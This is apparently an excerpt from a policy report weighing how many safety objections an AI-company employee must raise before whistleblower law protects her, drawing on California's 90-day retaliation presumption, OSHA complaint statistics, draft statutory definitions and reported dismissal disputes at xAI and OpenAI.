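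The calculation assumes that each objection carries the same risk and that the rule doesn't change anyone's behaviour. In practice, managers who knew the threshold would probably punish more people before it and fewer after it. The share of employees who go on to object again is also a guess. If it were 80%, about 52% of employees would reach the third objection, but managers would punish slightly more without a remedy, about 17%, because more would risk a second objection. Encouraging employees to persist therefore doesn't solve the problem. If only 30% went on, about 7% would reach the third objection and managers would punish about 13% before it.

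The share would also differ between employees. Gitau and colleagues point out that many people who work at frontier AI companies hold employer-sponsored visas, most commonly the H-1B. If they lose their jobs, they can also lose the right to stay in the country and years of progress towards permanent residency. These employees risk the most by objecting a second and third time, so a pattern rule would probably protect them least.

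### A firm with 400 objectors

The second calculation, also with invented numbers, concerns the firm. Suppose 400 of its staff each raise one objection a year, and the firm dismisses 4% of staff a year for reasons unrelated to safety, including 16 of the 400. If objections and dismissals are spread evenly over the year, each of the 16 has a 90 in 365 chance, or about 25%, of having objected in the 90 days before dismissal. The firm can therefore expect about 3.9 of these dismissals a year to look suspicious because of their timing.

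If a pattern rule cuts the number of staff who qualify from 400 to 40, the firm dismisses 1.6 of those 40 a year, and about 0.4 of those dismissals fall within 90 days of the objection that completed the pattern. This is a large saving for a firm that has to defend each such decision. But it comes entirely from excluding the other 360 objectors, and the calculation doesn't measure how many of them were right.

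This example assumes that objectors are no more likely than anyone else to lose their jobs for unrelated reasons, and it counts dismissals rather than lawsuits because many of the people dismissed would never sue. Its least realistic assumption is that all 400 objections would qualify under a single-objection rule. Many would be questions, complaints about workload or doubts too vague to identify a danger. If only a quarter of them described a specific hazard and something wrong with how the firm was handling it, 100 employees would qualify and the number of suspicious dismissals would fall to about one a year. Requiring a specific concern would thus give firms much of the saving from a sustained-concerns rule without excluding an employee who gives one clear warning.

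### California's 90-day presumption

The 90-day period in the example comes from California's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023), which took effect in January 2024. The bill amended section 98.6 of the Labor Code, a general ban on retaliation against workers who use their rights. If an employer takes a prohibited action within 90 days of protected activity, the section now creates "a rebuttable presumption in favor of the employee's claim". The bill added the same presumption to the state's equal pay law.

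The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Protected employee conduct* (2023), an analysis of the bill, explains how the 90-day presumption changes a case. Normally, the employee must first show protected activity, an adverse action and some causal link between them. If the employer then gives a lawful reason, the employee must show that this reason is a pretext. When the adverse action comes within 90 days of the protected activity, the law presumes the causal link, so the employee first needs to show only that the employer knew of the activity and took the action. The employer must then produce evidence of a lawful reason. If it does, the employee must still show pretext.

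The committee gave the example of a worker whose employer catches her stealing the day after she uses a right under the equal pay law. The presumption applies, but the employer can easily rebut it and need not hesitate to fire her. The presumption is meant to make it harder for employers to invent an excuse for firing someone who has just complained.

A coalition of employers that included the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. It argued that courts already considered timing and that 90 days is sometimes too long a gap to suggest a motive. It cited *Breeden*, in which the Supreme Court referred to decisions that found three months too long. It also gave the example of an employee who received a raise or promotion between the complaint and the punishment. These are fair reasons to doubt that a particular dismissal was retaliation, but an employer can still raise them to rebut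 the presumption.

In the firm example, the presumption makes it easier to get a claim past the first stage for each of the 3.9 suspicious dismissals, but doesn't change their number. A firm that recorded a poor performer's mistakes before she objected has to produce the records, while one that relied on a manager's vague impression would find the dismissal harder to defend. The firm might also wait until day 91 to dismiss her. She could still sue, but she would have to prove the causal link herself.

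The presumption covers many more dismissals when employees object often, since each new objection appears to start another 90 days. If each of the 400 employees objected four times a year at regular intervals, nearly all of the 16 innocent dismissals would fall within a presumption period. Weekly reports by evaluators create the same difficulty.

California limits some of its other presumptions more tightly. The California Labor Commissioner's *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination* lists a 30-day presumption for workers who complain about sick leave. A 30-day period would reduce the firm's figure from 3.9 to about 1.3. For workers with quotas, the California Legislature's *Cal. Lab. Code § 2105* applies a 90-day presumption to an employee's first request each calendar year for information about a quota or her own work speed, and to any complaint that the employer has broken the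 quota rules. Unlike a pattern rule, this law gives the presumption to the first request and not to later ones that year.

#### Which AI employees can use it

An employee who reports a violation of law under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code should be able to use the presumption in section 98.6, because section 98.6 covers conduct described in the chapter that includes 1102.5. Two law firms, LCW and Farella Braun + Martel (in *Navigating California's New Rebuttable Presumption Law*), read it this way. According to the Senate committee's analysis, section 1102.5 already had its own 90-day presumption, but neither the text of the section nor the Labor Commissioner's list mentions one.

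Section 98.6 less clearly covers employees who report under SB 53. According to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*, SB 53 put its whistleblower rules in a new Chapter 5.1, which section 98.6 doesn't name. An employee could argue that she is still covered because section 98.6 also protects workers who exercise "any rights afforded them". The Senate committee cites a court decision that this phrase means rights under the Labor Code, which includes Chapter 5.1. An employee who reports that her company broke its published safety framework can avoid this problem by also relying on section 1102.5, but one who reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no rule can't.

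It is also unclear how strong the employer's answer must be. GRSM's *Whistleblower Retaliation in California* explains that the California Supreme Court's decision in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) replaced the older three-step test with the contributing-factor test and the "clear and convincing" standard for the employer's defence, both of which the ERA also uses. If this standard applies to a section 1102.5 report that also benefits from the presumption, the employer can't win just by giving a plausible reason, and its exposure would be considerably greater than the Senate committee's description of the three steps suggests.

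Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add a 90-day presumption to the federal AI bill, using California's language. They say this language treats adverse action within 90 days as retaliation by default. That description is too strong if an employer can rebut the presumption by producing evidence of a lawful reason. The wording of section 98.6 is also circular. It applies the presumption to an action that the section "prohibited", but it prohibits an action only if the employer took it because of protected activity, which is what the law is supposed to presume. The quota law avoids this problem by referring to "any adverse action".

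Legislators who worry about firms' exposure can therefore shorten, restrict or omit the presumption and still protect the first objection. Without a presumption, the 3.9 employees would have to find some evidence of a causal link, and those the firm dismissed for unrelated reasons would often fail.

### Surveys of workers

The surveys, statistics and studies below can help readers judge whether the assumptions in the two examples are plausible. None of them compares a law that protects one objection with a law that requires several.

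The Senate committee relied on survey findings from the National Employment Law Project and the California Coalition for Worker Power, both sponsors of the bill. According to the committee's summary, which gives no sample size, 38% of California workers had experienced a violation at work. Of those workers, 10% reported it to a government agency and 47% told nobody. More than half of the workers who reported a violation to their employer or an agency said that the employer retaliated.

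That figure is far higher than the 10% risk in the employee example, but they measure different things. Workers in the survey judged for themselves what counted as retaliation, and someone who reported several times could have suffered it at any stage. Most of the workers were presumably not engineers with scarce skills, whom an AI developer might hesitate to lose. The summary also doesn't include how many people reported a problem twice, so it can't replace the invented 60%.

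In the survey, over 40% of workers said that fear of dismissal or discipline had kept them from pushing for improvements at work, including 55% of Black workers and 46% of Latinx workers. If the same fear makes people reluctant to object a second time, a pattern rule would exclude some groups more than others. But that is an inference, since the question was about pushing for improvements in general.

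### What happens to complaints

OSHA publishes the results of its investigations under each federal whistleblower law, which gives legislators some indication of the volume of claims. The table totals its decisions for fiscal years 2018 to 2023, the latest year on OSHA's data page as of May 2026.

| Law | Decisions | Merit found | Settled | Dismissed | Withdrawn or taken to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
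| Energy Reorganization Act | 159 | 2 | 43 | 91 (57%) | 23 |
| Federal Railroad Safety Act | 1,318 | 20 | 168 | 895 (68%) | 235 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | 803 | 9 | 156 | 466 (58%) | 172 |
| AIR21 (aviation) | 484 | 13 | 81 | 330 (68%) | 60 |
| Occupational Safety and Health Act | 12,957 | 105 | 3,443 | 6,966 (54%) | 2,443 |

OSHA can dismiss a case because the employee filed late, couldn't show a causal link or had suffered no adverse action, so the dismissals don't prove that most claims are weak. The figures don't separate these reasons, or single complaints from repeated ones. They also cover only the first decision. In several of the cases that courts and the Administrative Review Board decided, the employee won or lost much later. Settlements are just as hard to interpret, because an employer may settle to avoid losing or to save legal costs.

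Comparing the laws can't isolate the effect of a threshold either, since all five protect a single complaint. But it gives some reason to doubt that a broad definition makes claims easy to win. In 2021, two appeals courts read the railway law as protecting any honest report of a hazard, yet OSHA dismissed about two-thirds of railway complaints in these years. However, the figures mostly predate those decisions.

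The nuclear law offers the best evidence that protecting a single objection would not bring a flood of cases. It protects a single notice to the employer, yet OSHA opened only 106 cases under it in the six years, and the annual number fell from 31 to 13. An AI law might attract more cases because AI employees may have more money at stake and disagree about safety in an industry with fewer settled rules. The nuclear number could also be low because workers don't know the law or don't expect it to help them.

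State figures suggest that retaliation claims are hard to win. SB 497's author told the committee that the state had dismissed just over 90% of the retaliation claims in its most recent report, and blamed this largely on the burden of proof. That may be right, but the dismissal rate would also be high if many claims were unfounded.

More claims could also hurt employees, because investigators would have less time for each. Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections* reports that OSHA opened 3,352 cases in 2025, while its full-time whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025. OSHA counted 3,243 new cases in 2023, so the number per staff member rose from about 22 to about 29. The Labor Department also plans to move 38 of the 114 to a new office that would handle complaints under laws other than the Occupational Safety and Health Act,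 presumably including a federal AI law. If Congress protected single objections without paying for more investigators, an evaluator with a strong claim might have to wait behind people with weak ones.

### Thirty whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how people report wrongdoing. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers by the Government Accountability Project and on Wikipedia. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. For each case, they spent about 90 to 180 minutes filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work. Where they couldn't establish a fact, they gave a range that allows for either answer.

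Between 57% and 67% of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and 20% to 30% lost their jobs unjustly. Half made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last report outside it, so at least ten of the 15 who began inside later reported outside. One of the 30 was Walter Tamosaitis, the Hanford engineer who brought a list of 50 concerns to a meeting.

Well-known whistleblowers often do persist, but this gives only limited support for a pattern rule. The sample includes only people who succeeded in exposing something, as Beri and Baker acknowledge, and it overrepresents famous cases. Someone who objected once, lost her job and gave up would almost never appear on either list. The study therefore can't show how often a single objection fixes a problem or ends a career. With 30 cases, chance alone could also move a figure of 50% by about 18 percentage points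 in either direction.

People who get no adequate answer inside an organisation often take the matter outside it. Beri and Baker note that a 2019 study by Vandekerckhove and Phillips also found this tendency. A rule that left early internal reports unprotected would give employees less reason to report internally first. It would also place a greater burden on people already under strain. In a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers that Beri and Baker cite, 13 reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia.

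Beri and Baker also found that in 40% to 83% of the cases, the whistleblower had to overcome doubts that anyone would act on the report. Such doubts would probably deter some employees from objecting again after a manager has ignored their first objection, even if they don't fear dismissal.

### True and false reports

Economists have studied how incentives affect true and false reports, but the work that Beri and Baker describe is mostly about paying whistleblowers. Wallmeier's 2023 review of experiments found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing, but the results were mixed on whether money weakens people's moral reasons for reporting. In Heyes and Kapur's 2009 model, the best policy depends on why whistleblowers come forward, so a rule that suits people who act from conscience may not suit people who want money or revenge. At least 87% of the whistleblowers in the 30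 cases seemed to have a moral motive, but at least a third also seemed to hold a grudge, so a sincere warning can easily come from someone on bad terms with their manager.

In Givati's 2016 model, as Beri and Baker describe it, the number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed. If false reports succeed too often, a firm will expect to pay a penalty whether or not it obeys the law, so it has less reason to obey. The same reasoning applies to choosing a threshold for retaliation claims. If any dismissed employee could win by pointing to an old objection, a firm would gain little from treating its critics fairly, but it still has good reason to treat them fairly if unfounded claims nearly always fail, even if it has to answer more of them.

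On this view, the 3.9 suspicious dismissals in the firm example would damage incentives only if employees often won cases over them. How often they win depends largely on the reasonable-belief test, the proof of causation and the employer's defence. Changing those rules would be a more direct way to stop false claims from succeeding than requiring honest employees to object again.

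## Writing the definition and testing it on AI cases

A legislator who has chosen a threshold still has to put it into words that a judge can apply to an email or a chat message. The four definitions below are illustrations and don't come from any statute or bill. Each completes the same opening words, so only the threshold differs.

> An employer may not punish an employee because she told a supervisor, or anyone else at the company with authority to investigate or correct the matter, about ...

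- (A) any concern about the safety of the company's AI systems, if she reasonably believed that the concern was justified.
- (B) a concern about the safety of the company's AI systems that she raised on at least two occasions, if she reasonably believed each time that it was justified.
- (C) a specific danger to the public from the company's AI systems, if she reasonably believed that the danger existed. If no single communication identifies the danger, those about the same matter count together, from the date of the one that completes the description.
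- (D) a danger to the public from the company's AI systems that the company had failed to address, if she reasonably believed both that the danger existed and that the company had failed to address it.

> This applies whether she spoke or wrote, whatever her motive, whether or not someone had already reported the matter, and whether or not reporting it was part of her job.

The closing sentence follows Ganz and Koch, who say employers often defeat valid claims by pointing to an earlier disclosure or a mixed motive. Even with the words "whatever her motive", the belief must still be sincere. The law would cover an engineer who objects partly to protect her job if she also believes what she says, but not if she made the danger up.

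The definition's opening words exclude concerns raised only with ordinary teammates, as do SB 53 and the federal bill. Parties would dispute whether posts in large chat channels count, since a manager may be a member but never read the messages. A drafter could count any message posted where a supervisor would normally see it, though the employee would still have to prove that the employer knew about it.

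### What lawyers would dispute

Definition A is the shortest and would need the most interpretation. "Safety" could cover both a model that helps someone build a weapon and one that gives bad tax advice, so employers would ask courts to narrow it. A judge also can't decide whether a concern was justified without knowing what it was. If the employee wrote only "I don't like this release", her lawyer would have to explain the concern afterwards, and the employer would say the lawyer had invented it. Judges who saw many such claims would probably start to require a specific danger, as they did under the ERA's catch-all clause. Legislators who chose A to avoid a specificity test might then get one written by judges.

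Under Definition B, the parties could dispute what counts as two occasions. An engineer might write at 10:00 that the safeguards are weak, and explain at 10:05 after her manager asks what she means. Her lawyer would call that two occasions, and the company's lawyer would call it one conversation. Requiring a day between occasions would settle this dispute but exclude an engineer who learns of a problem the afternoon before a launch. If an engineer first criticised a filter and then the test that should have caught its failure, the parties would also dispute whether she had raised the same concern twice.

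A drafter could try to stop managers from dismissing employees after their first objection by also protecting anyone who was about to object again, much as the ERA protects people who are about to testify. But the employee would have to prove that she meant to object again and that her manager expected her to, which would be hard if she had never mentioned her plans.

Most disputes under definition C would be about the word "specific". A drafter could add that a description is specific enough if the recipient can tell what might go wrong and which model, test or decision is involved. The employee shouldn't have to estimate a probability, name a victim or state facts the recipient already knows. The rule about several messages would add disputes over dates, because the company may have decided to dismiss the employee just before she sent the message that completed the description.

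C covers a danger even if the employee doesn't criticise how the company is handling it, so it includes an evaluator's routine findings. A drafter who thought this too broad could also require the employee to identify something wrong with the company's handling. That would bring C closer to the successful nuclear claims but exclude an evaluator who discovers a danger that nobody at the company has had a chance to handle.

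Definition D resembles the federal bill's "appropriately respond" clause and is similarly weak on first reports. Parties would argue about when a company that is still considering a problem has failed to address it, and whether opening a ticket counts as addressing it. A fixed period, such as 14 days, would set a clear deadline, but the employee would be unprotected until it passed, and some launches would happen before then. An exception for imminent danger would help her, but the parties would then dispute what "imminent" means.

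### Five invented situations

In each of these situations, the employee's message reaches her manager. The company dismisses her the next day and admits the message was the reason, so only the threshold for protection is in dispute.

1. An engineer emails that Friday's release will go ahead without a test that the company ran on its previous model. The test checks whether the model gives working instructions for making a pathogen.
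2. An evaluator disputes the "medium" rating of a flaw that is already in the company's log. She writes that it should be "high", because one sentence from a user gets past the model's refusal to write malware, and the company doesn't have to fix medium flaws before release.
3. A researcher writes in the team's chat that the launch "feels rushed and kind of scary".
4. An engineer asks on Monday why the filter for questions about chemical weapons is off in the trial version. On Tuesday, she asks whether the public version will copy the trial version's settings. On Wednesday, she writes, "The release team says yes."
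5. A data engineer warns that a model repeats real medical records from its training data. The company checks 10,000 outputs, finds no real records, and sends her the method and results. She repeats the warning with no new facts and no reason to doubt the check, and the company dismisses her for the second warning.

| Situation | A: any concern | B: raised twice | C: specific danger, or several messages together | D: danger not addressed |
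|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Missing test | Protected | Not protected | Protected | Probably protected |
| 2. Severity rating | Protected | Not protected | Protected | Uncertain |
| 3. Vague remark | Uncertain | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| 4. Three partial messages | Uncertain | Probably not protected | Protected from Wednesday | Probably not protected |
| 5. Repeat after a reasoned answer | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

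The engineer who emailed about the missing test has a good claim under D only if the company already knew about the risk. It had tested its previous model for the same risk, so she can argue that it chose to handle the danger by leaving out the test. If someone had deleted the test from the schedule by mistake, the company could answer that it hadn't failed to address the problem, because it first learned of it from her email.

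The evaluator is protected under C because she says what the lower rating would leave unfixed. Without that explanation, her case would resemble that of David Sanders, who disputed a rating at a nuclear plant but never said what harm it would do. Under D, the company would argue that it had addressed the flaw by logging and rating it. She would answer that the rating was the failure, and a judge could reasonably agree with either side. Under B, her lawyer might count the log entry as the first occasion, but only if she had written it.

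The researcher's remark is the main example of what A would add. One judge might accept her later explanation of what scared her, but another might find that the message raised no concern anyone could assess. Some of the firm's many objectors in the earlier cost example would be in her position. Her manager can resolve this by asking what she means. If she answers that nobody has tested the model's new access to users' bank accounts, that answer qualifies under C on its own.

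The fourth situation shows how a repetition rule can fail an employee who writes three times. Each message adds a different fact, so it is hard to say that she raised any concern twice. Only C clearly lets a judge combine the facts and see that the company is about to release a model without its filter. Even under C, she has no protection on Tuesday evening, when she has asked two questions and nobody has confirmed the danger. She could have protected herself on Monday by writing that a release without the filter would let users get help with chemical weapons.

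In the fifth situation, none of the four definitions protects the data engineer's second warning, because she no longer has a reasonable belief. If her first warning also contributed to the dismissal, A and C would protect her for it, since her belief was reasonable when she sent it. B would not protect her for either warning, because she raised the concern only once while her belief was reasonable. If a drafter deleted "each time" from B, the law might protect her because she repeated a warning that she no longer had good reason to believe.

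B protects none of the five, including the two employees who wrote more than once. That score is unfair to B because the cases are meant to be difficult. If the first engineer had sent her email again on Wednesday and the company had dismissed her on Thursday, B would have protected her too.

### Devin Kim's suit against xAI

Devin Kim joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in 2024 and later led research tooling for post-training, the stage at which a developer shapes a trained model's behaviour. On 9 June 2026 he sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California state court. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he alleges retaliation and wrongful discharge, and that neither company immediately responded to requests for comment. eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns* (2026) noted that no court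 had tested his claims, so the account below is his allegation.

Kim says he complained repeatedly that xAI was neglecting safety in developing its chatbot, Grok. He says this neglect "virtually guaranteed" that the company would break the law, in ways ranging from fomenting discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. His supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, allegedly ignored Musk's instructions on safety testing and told Kim that "AI will kill us all anyway", according to Financial Express. In mid-September 2025, shortly before Kim was due to present his safety findings, Ba allegedly called him into his office and said they should go their separate ways.

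SB 53 took effect more than three months after the dismissal, so Kim would more naturally rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which covers reports of illegality. That may explain why his complaint emphasises unlawful acts. According to 凤凰网's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's coverage, he feared violations of laws on internet regulation, consumer protection, unfair business practices, and weapons and explosives. xAI could answer that he predicted violations but didn't report one. He also alleges that Ba misrepresented data about a model called Grok Code 1 to avoid testing required by EU rules, but a breach of EU law alone wouldn't help him under section 1102.5.

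Under any of the four definitions, Kim would have to prove what he said, when and to whom. In Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), he says he complained to his supervisors, who are proper recipients under the opening words that all four definitions share.

Definition A would require one such complaint and a reasonable belief behind it. Definition B would require two complaints about the same concern, and the word "repeatedly" in a lawsuit doesn't prove he made them. If he raised discrimination in one meeting and weapons in another, xAI could argue that he raised each concern only once. He could reply that both were examples of one concern, the lack of safety testing.

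Definition C would shift attention to what the warnings said. It would exclude "xAI doesn't prioritise safety" as too general, but cover a warning that a particular version of Grok would give weapons instructions because nobody had tested it for them. Kim says he was proved right when Grok later compared itself to Hitler. That could help show that his belief was reasonable, but it doesn't show how specific his warnings were.

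D raises the question of who counts as "the company". Kim says that Musk wanted proper testing, that Ba resisted it and that Musk had to intervene over one release. xAI might argue that it addressed the danger when Musk stepped in, and might point out that Kim worked to re-evaluate Grok's political bias after the Hitler episode. Kim could answer that an instruction from Musk did not address the danger if the supervisor in charge ignored it.

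None of the four definitions clearly covers the presentation, because Kim never gave it, so it matters mainly as evidence of motive. Any slides or summary he sent in advance would count as communications if they met the test. Ganz and Koch recommend protecting people whom an employer believes "to be, or to become, whistleblowers", which would protect an employee whose manager dismissed them to stop a presentation.

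The remaining questions are about causation. It would matter whether Ba knew what Kim planned to present, when Ba decided to dismiss him, and whether the company had earlier recorded any criticism of Kim's work. California's 90-day presumption could help Kim if he can show that he made a protected complaint after about the middle of June 2025. LatestLY's *Elon Musk's xAI Sued by Former Engineer Over Grok Safety Whistleblowing Claims* reports his claim that xAI gave no satisfactory reason for dismissing him. It also reproduces a friendly post from October 2025 in which he announced that September had been his last month and praised the systems his team had built. xAI might use the post to suggest that he left amicably, but it would be weak evidence, since people who need another job often write politely about the last one.

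### The OpenAI executive

OpenAI's dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister in early January 2026 is a better example of a dispute where the employer's reason may matter more than the threshold. She was the vice president who led the product policy team, which writes the rules for using OpenAI's products and helps design their enforcement. Mint's *OpenAI executive who opposed ‘adult mode’ fired for sexual discrimination*, a Wall Street Journal report, relies on people familiar with the matter for much of its account. They say she told colleagues she opposed a planned feature for erotic conversations in ChatGPT and feared it would harm users. She also reportedly said OpenAI's measures against child exploitation content weren't effective enough and the company couldn't adequately keep adult content away from teenagers.

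She calls OpenAI's stated reason, sexual discrimination against a male colleague, "absolutely false". A company spokeswoman said that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure "was not related to any issue she raised".

The word "colleagues" leaves it unclear whether the vice president told anyone with the authority to delay the feature. If she did, A would probably protect even her general opposition. Protection under B would depend on whether she raised the same point twice, which the press account doesn't establish.

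Under C, her fear of "harmful effects" might be too vague by itself, but the alleged remark about teenagers identifies who could be harmed and how. D would be harder to apply because OpenAI hadn't launched the feature. The company could say it was still working on the safeguards, and she could say it was preparing to launch with safeguards it knew were inadequate. Her concerns fell within her team's work, so a law that excluded duty speech might defeat her claim whichever definition it used.

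The case would probably depend on whether OpenAI dismissed her because of her objections. Sayidali and colleagues say that the dismissal came within weeks of them. Mint reports that she raised them before her dismissal, which followed a leave of absence, but doesn't say when. A dismissal within weeks would suggest retaliation much more strongly than one many months later.

A judge would need to know when the male colleague complained, who investigated, and whether the people who decided knew about her objections. Other employees also opposed the feature, so the judge could ask whether OpenAI kept them on. If it did, that would support the company's account, though an executive's opposition may have been more inconvenient than theirs. The judge should also compare her treatment with that of other senior staff whom OpenAI found to have discriminated.

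The truth of the allegation wouldn't settle the case. OpenAI could win even if the allegation were false, as long as it had made a sincere mistake and retaliation played no part, as in the Westinghouse case. Under a contributing-factor test, the employee could win despite a true allegation if her objections contributed to her dismissal and OpenAI couldn't prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

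### What an employee should write down

Kim and Beiermeister would both need dated evidence of their words. An employee who objects in a meeting can create some by sending her manager a short message the same day. The engineer with the three-day testing window might write:

> This morning I told you that three days is too short to test the new model. Last time, the test for dangerous biological instructions took two weeks, and we found two failures in the second week. If we release on Friday, we won't know whether this model has the same fault. Please run the full test first or postpone the release.

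The message identifies the danger, the decision she thinks is wrong and the facts behind her belief. She also makes a request her manager can grant or refuse. The message would satisfy A and C at once, and would help under D because the company already knows about the earlier failures. She should also record any reply. If she writes again, she should mention the first message and say what has changed or why the answer didn't resolve the problem.

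It is also useful for her to keep a private chronology of her conversations, with the date, the people present and any ticket number. She should take legal advice before copying confidential files to a personal account, because the protection for her objection may not cover the copying.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how badly informal records can serve employees. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the company. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to the press. OpenAI says the three researchers broke its rules on sensitive information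 and that it didn't dismiss them for raising safety concerns.

Security staff who examined the researchers' phones saw that some researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal. Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders gave this as a reason for dismissing them. The company says it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. They protect secrets if someone steals a phone, but they also delete the evidence a researcher would need to show she had shared nothing confidential.

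Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about a safety proposal, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. A written authorisation that named the person, the subject and the document would make that account much easier to check. Korbak says the company dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit investigating an OpenAI incident, although talking to METR was his job (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). If that is right, he needed a record of which channels and topics his job allowed.

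### How a firm should log, answer and close an objection

A firm should keep one entry for each concern, written in the employee's own words. If a manager records the engineer's message as "tension over launch date", the entry no longer mentions the danger. The entry should also show when the concern arrived, who must answer it and by when. When an employee objects in a chat or a meeting, the manager should log the objection for her, because the people who most need protection may never use the official form.

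The deadline for answering an objection should depend on when the decision will be made. SB 53's monthly updates suit a long investigation, but they come too late for an engineer who objects on Tuesday to a Friday release. She needs an answer by Thursday from someone who can postpone the release. Ganz and Koch recommend that the internal channel be independent of executive management and the legal team, ideally under the board's control. That independence matters most when the employee is criticising an executive, but sending every ordinary technical objection to the board would take too long.

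An answer should include reasons and evidence that the employee can assess. A manager might write:

> We will release on Friday. We repeated the biological test with the 40 prompts most like the two that failed last time, and found no failures. We will continue the full test after release and withdraw the model if we find a failure. We have recorded that you still disagree.

The engineer may think the decision is bad, and she could fairly reply that a withdrawal comes too late for anyone who already used the instructions. But she now knows what the company did and can say what is missing. The record also helps the company if she later repeats her first message without responding to the new test. A reply of "We've considered this" would do much less to make her continuing belief unreasonable.

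The last sentence lets the company close the entry without claiming that she agrees. If a firm marks an entry "decided, employee disagrees", it can avoid the kind of argument judges had over whether Sanders had given in. The firm should also note what would reopen the matter, such as a new test result or a change in the model.

### How bad records appear in a dispute

An undated screenshot of a chat may prove that an employee warned her manager about a filter, but not that she did so before he decided to dismiss her. It may also leave out the preceding message, which could show that "this isn't safe" referred to a server or a staircase. Both sides should keep the original thread, with its dates and any edits. A firm that routinely deletes chats after 30 days should stop deleting them once someone objects or threatens a claim.

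An unanswered ticket is better evidence for the employee. It shows when the company received her concern, and under D it may be her best proof that the company failed to address it. Some software closes tickets automatically after a period of inactivity, so a log can show "resolved" even if nobody has read the report. A judge should check whether the log records who closed the ticket and why.

Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, a request that apparently went unanswered, and that in September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. A dated copy of Wang's request would support her account of how she came to have the access, but it would not show whether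 she mishandled anything she read.

Reasons for dismissal that first appear in writing after the dismissal are the most damaging to an employer. A file may contain three years of good reviews, then a long memo about poor teamwork written the day after the employee's lawyer contacted the company in writing. The memo could still be accurate, but nobody can tell whether the manager held those views before the employee's objection. The manager should write down his reasons when he makes the decision, along with the events that led to it and their dates. Someone outside his team should compare those reasons with the log of concerns before the company acts.

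The three OpenAI researchers say the company never explained in writing what information they had allegedly mishandled. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi quotes an early company statement that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". After they published a letter about their dismissal, OpenAI said it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026).

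The two statements are compatible. A company may have good reasons not to publish details about its former staff or its secrets, but on the day it dismisses an employee, it could still give them a confidential letter identifying the rule, the conduct and the evidence. If the researchers sued, a judge could then compare OpenAI's defence with the reasons it had given before anyone accused it of retaliation.
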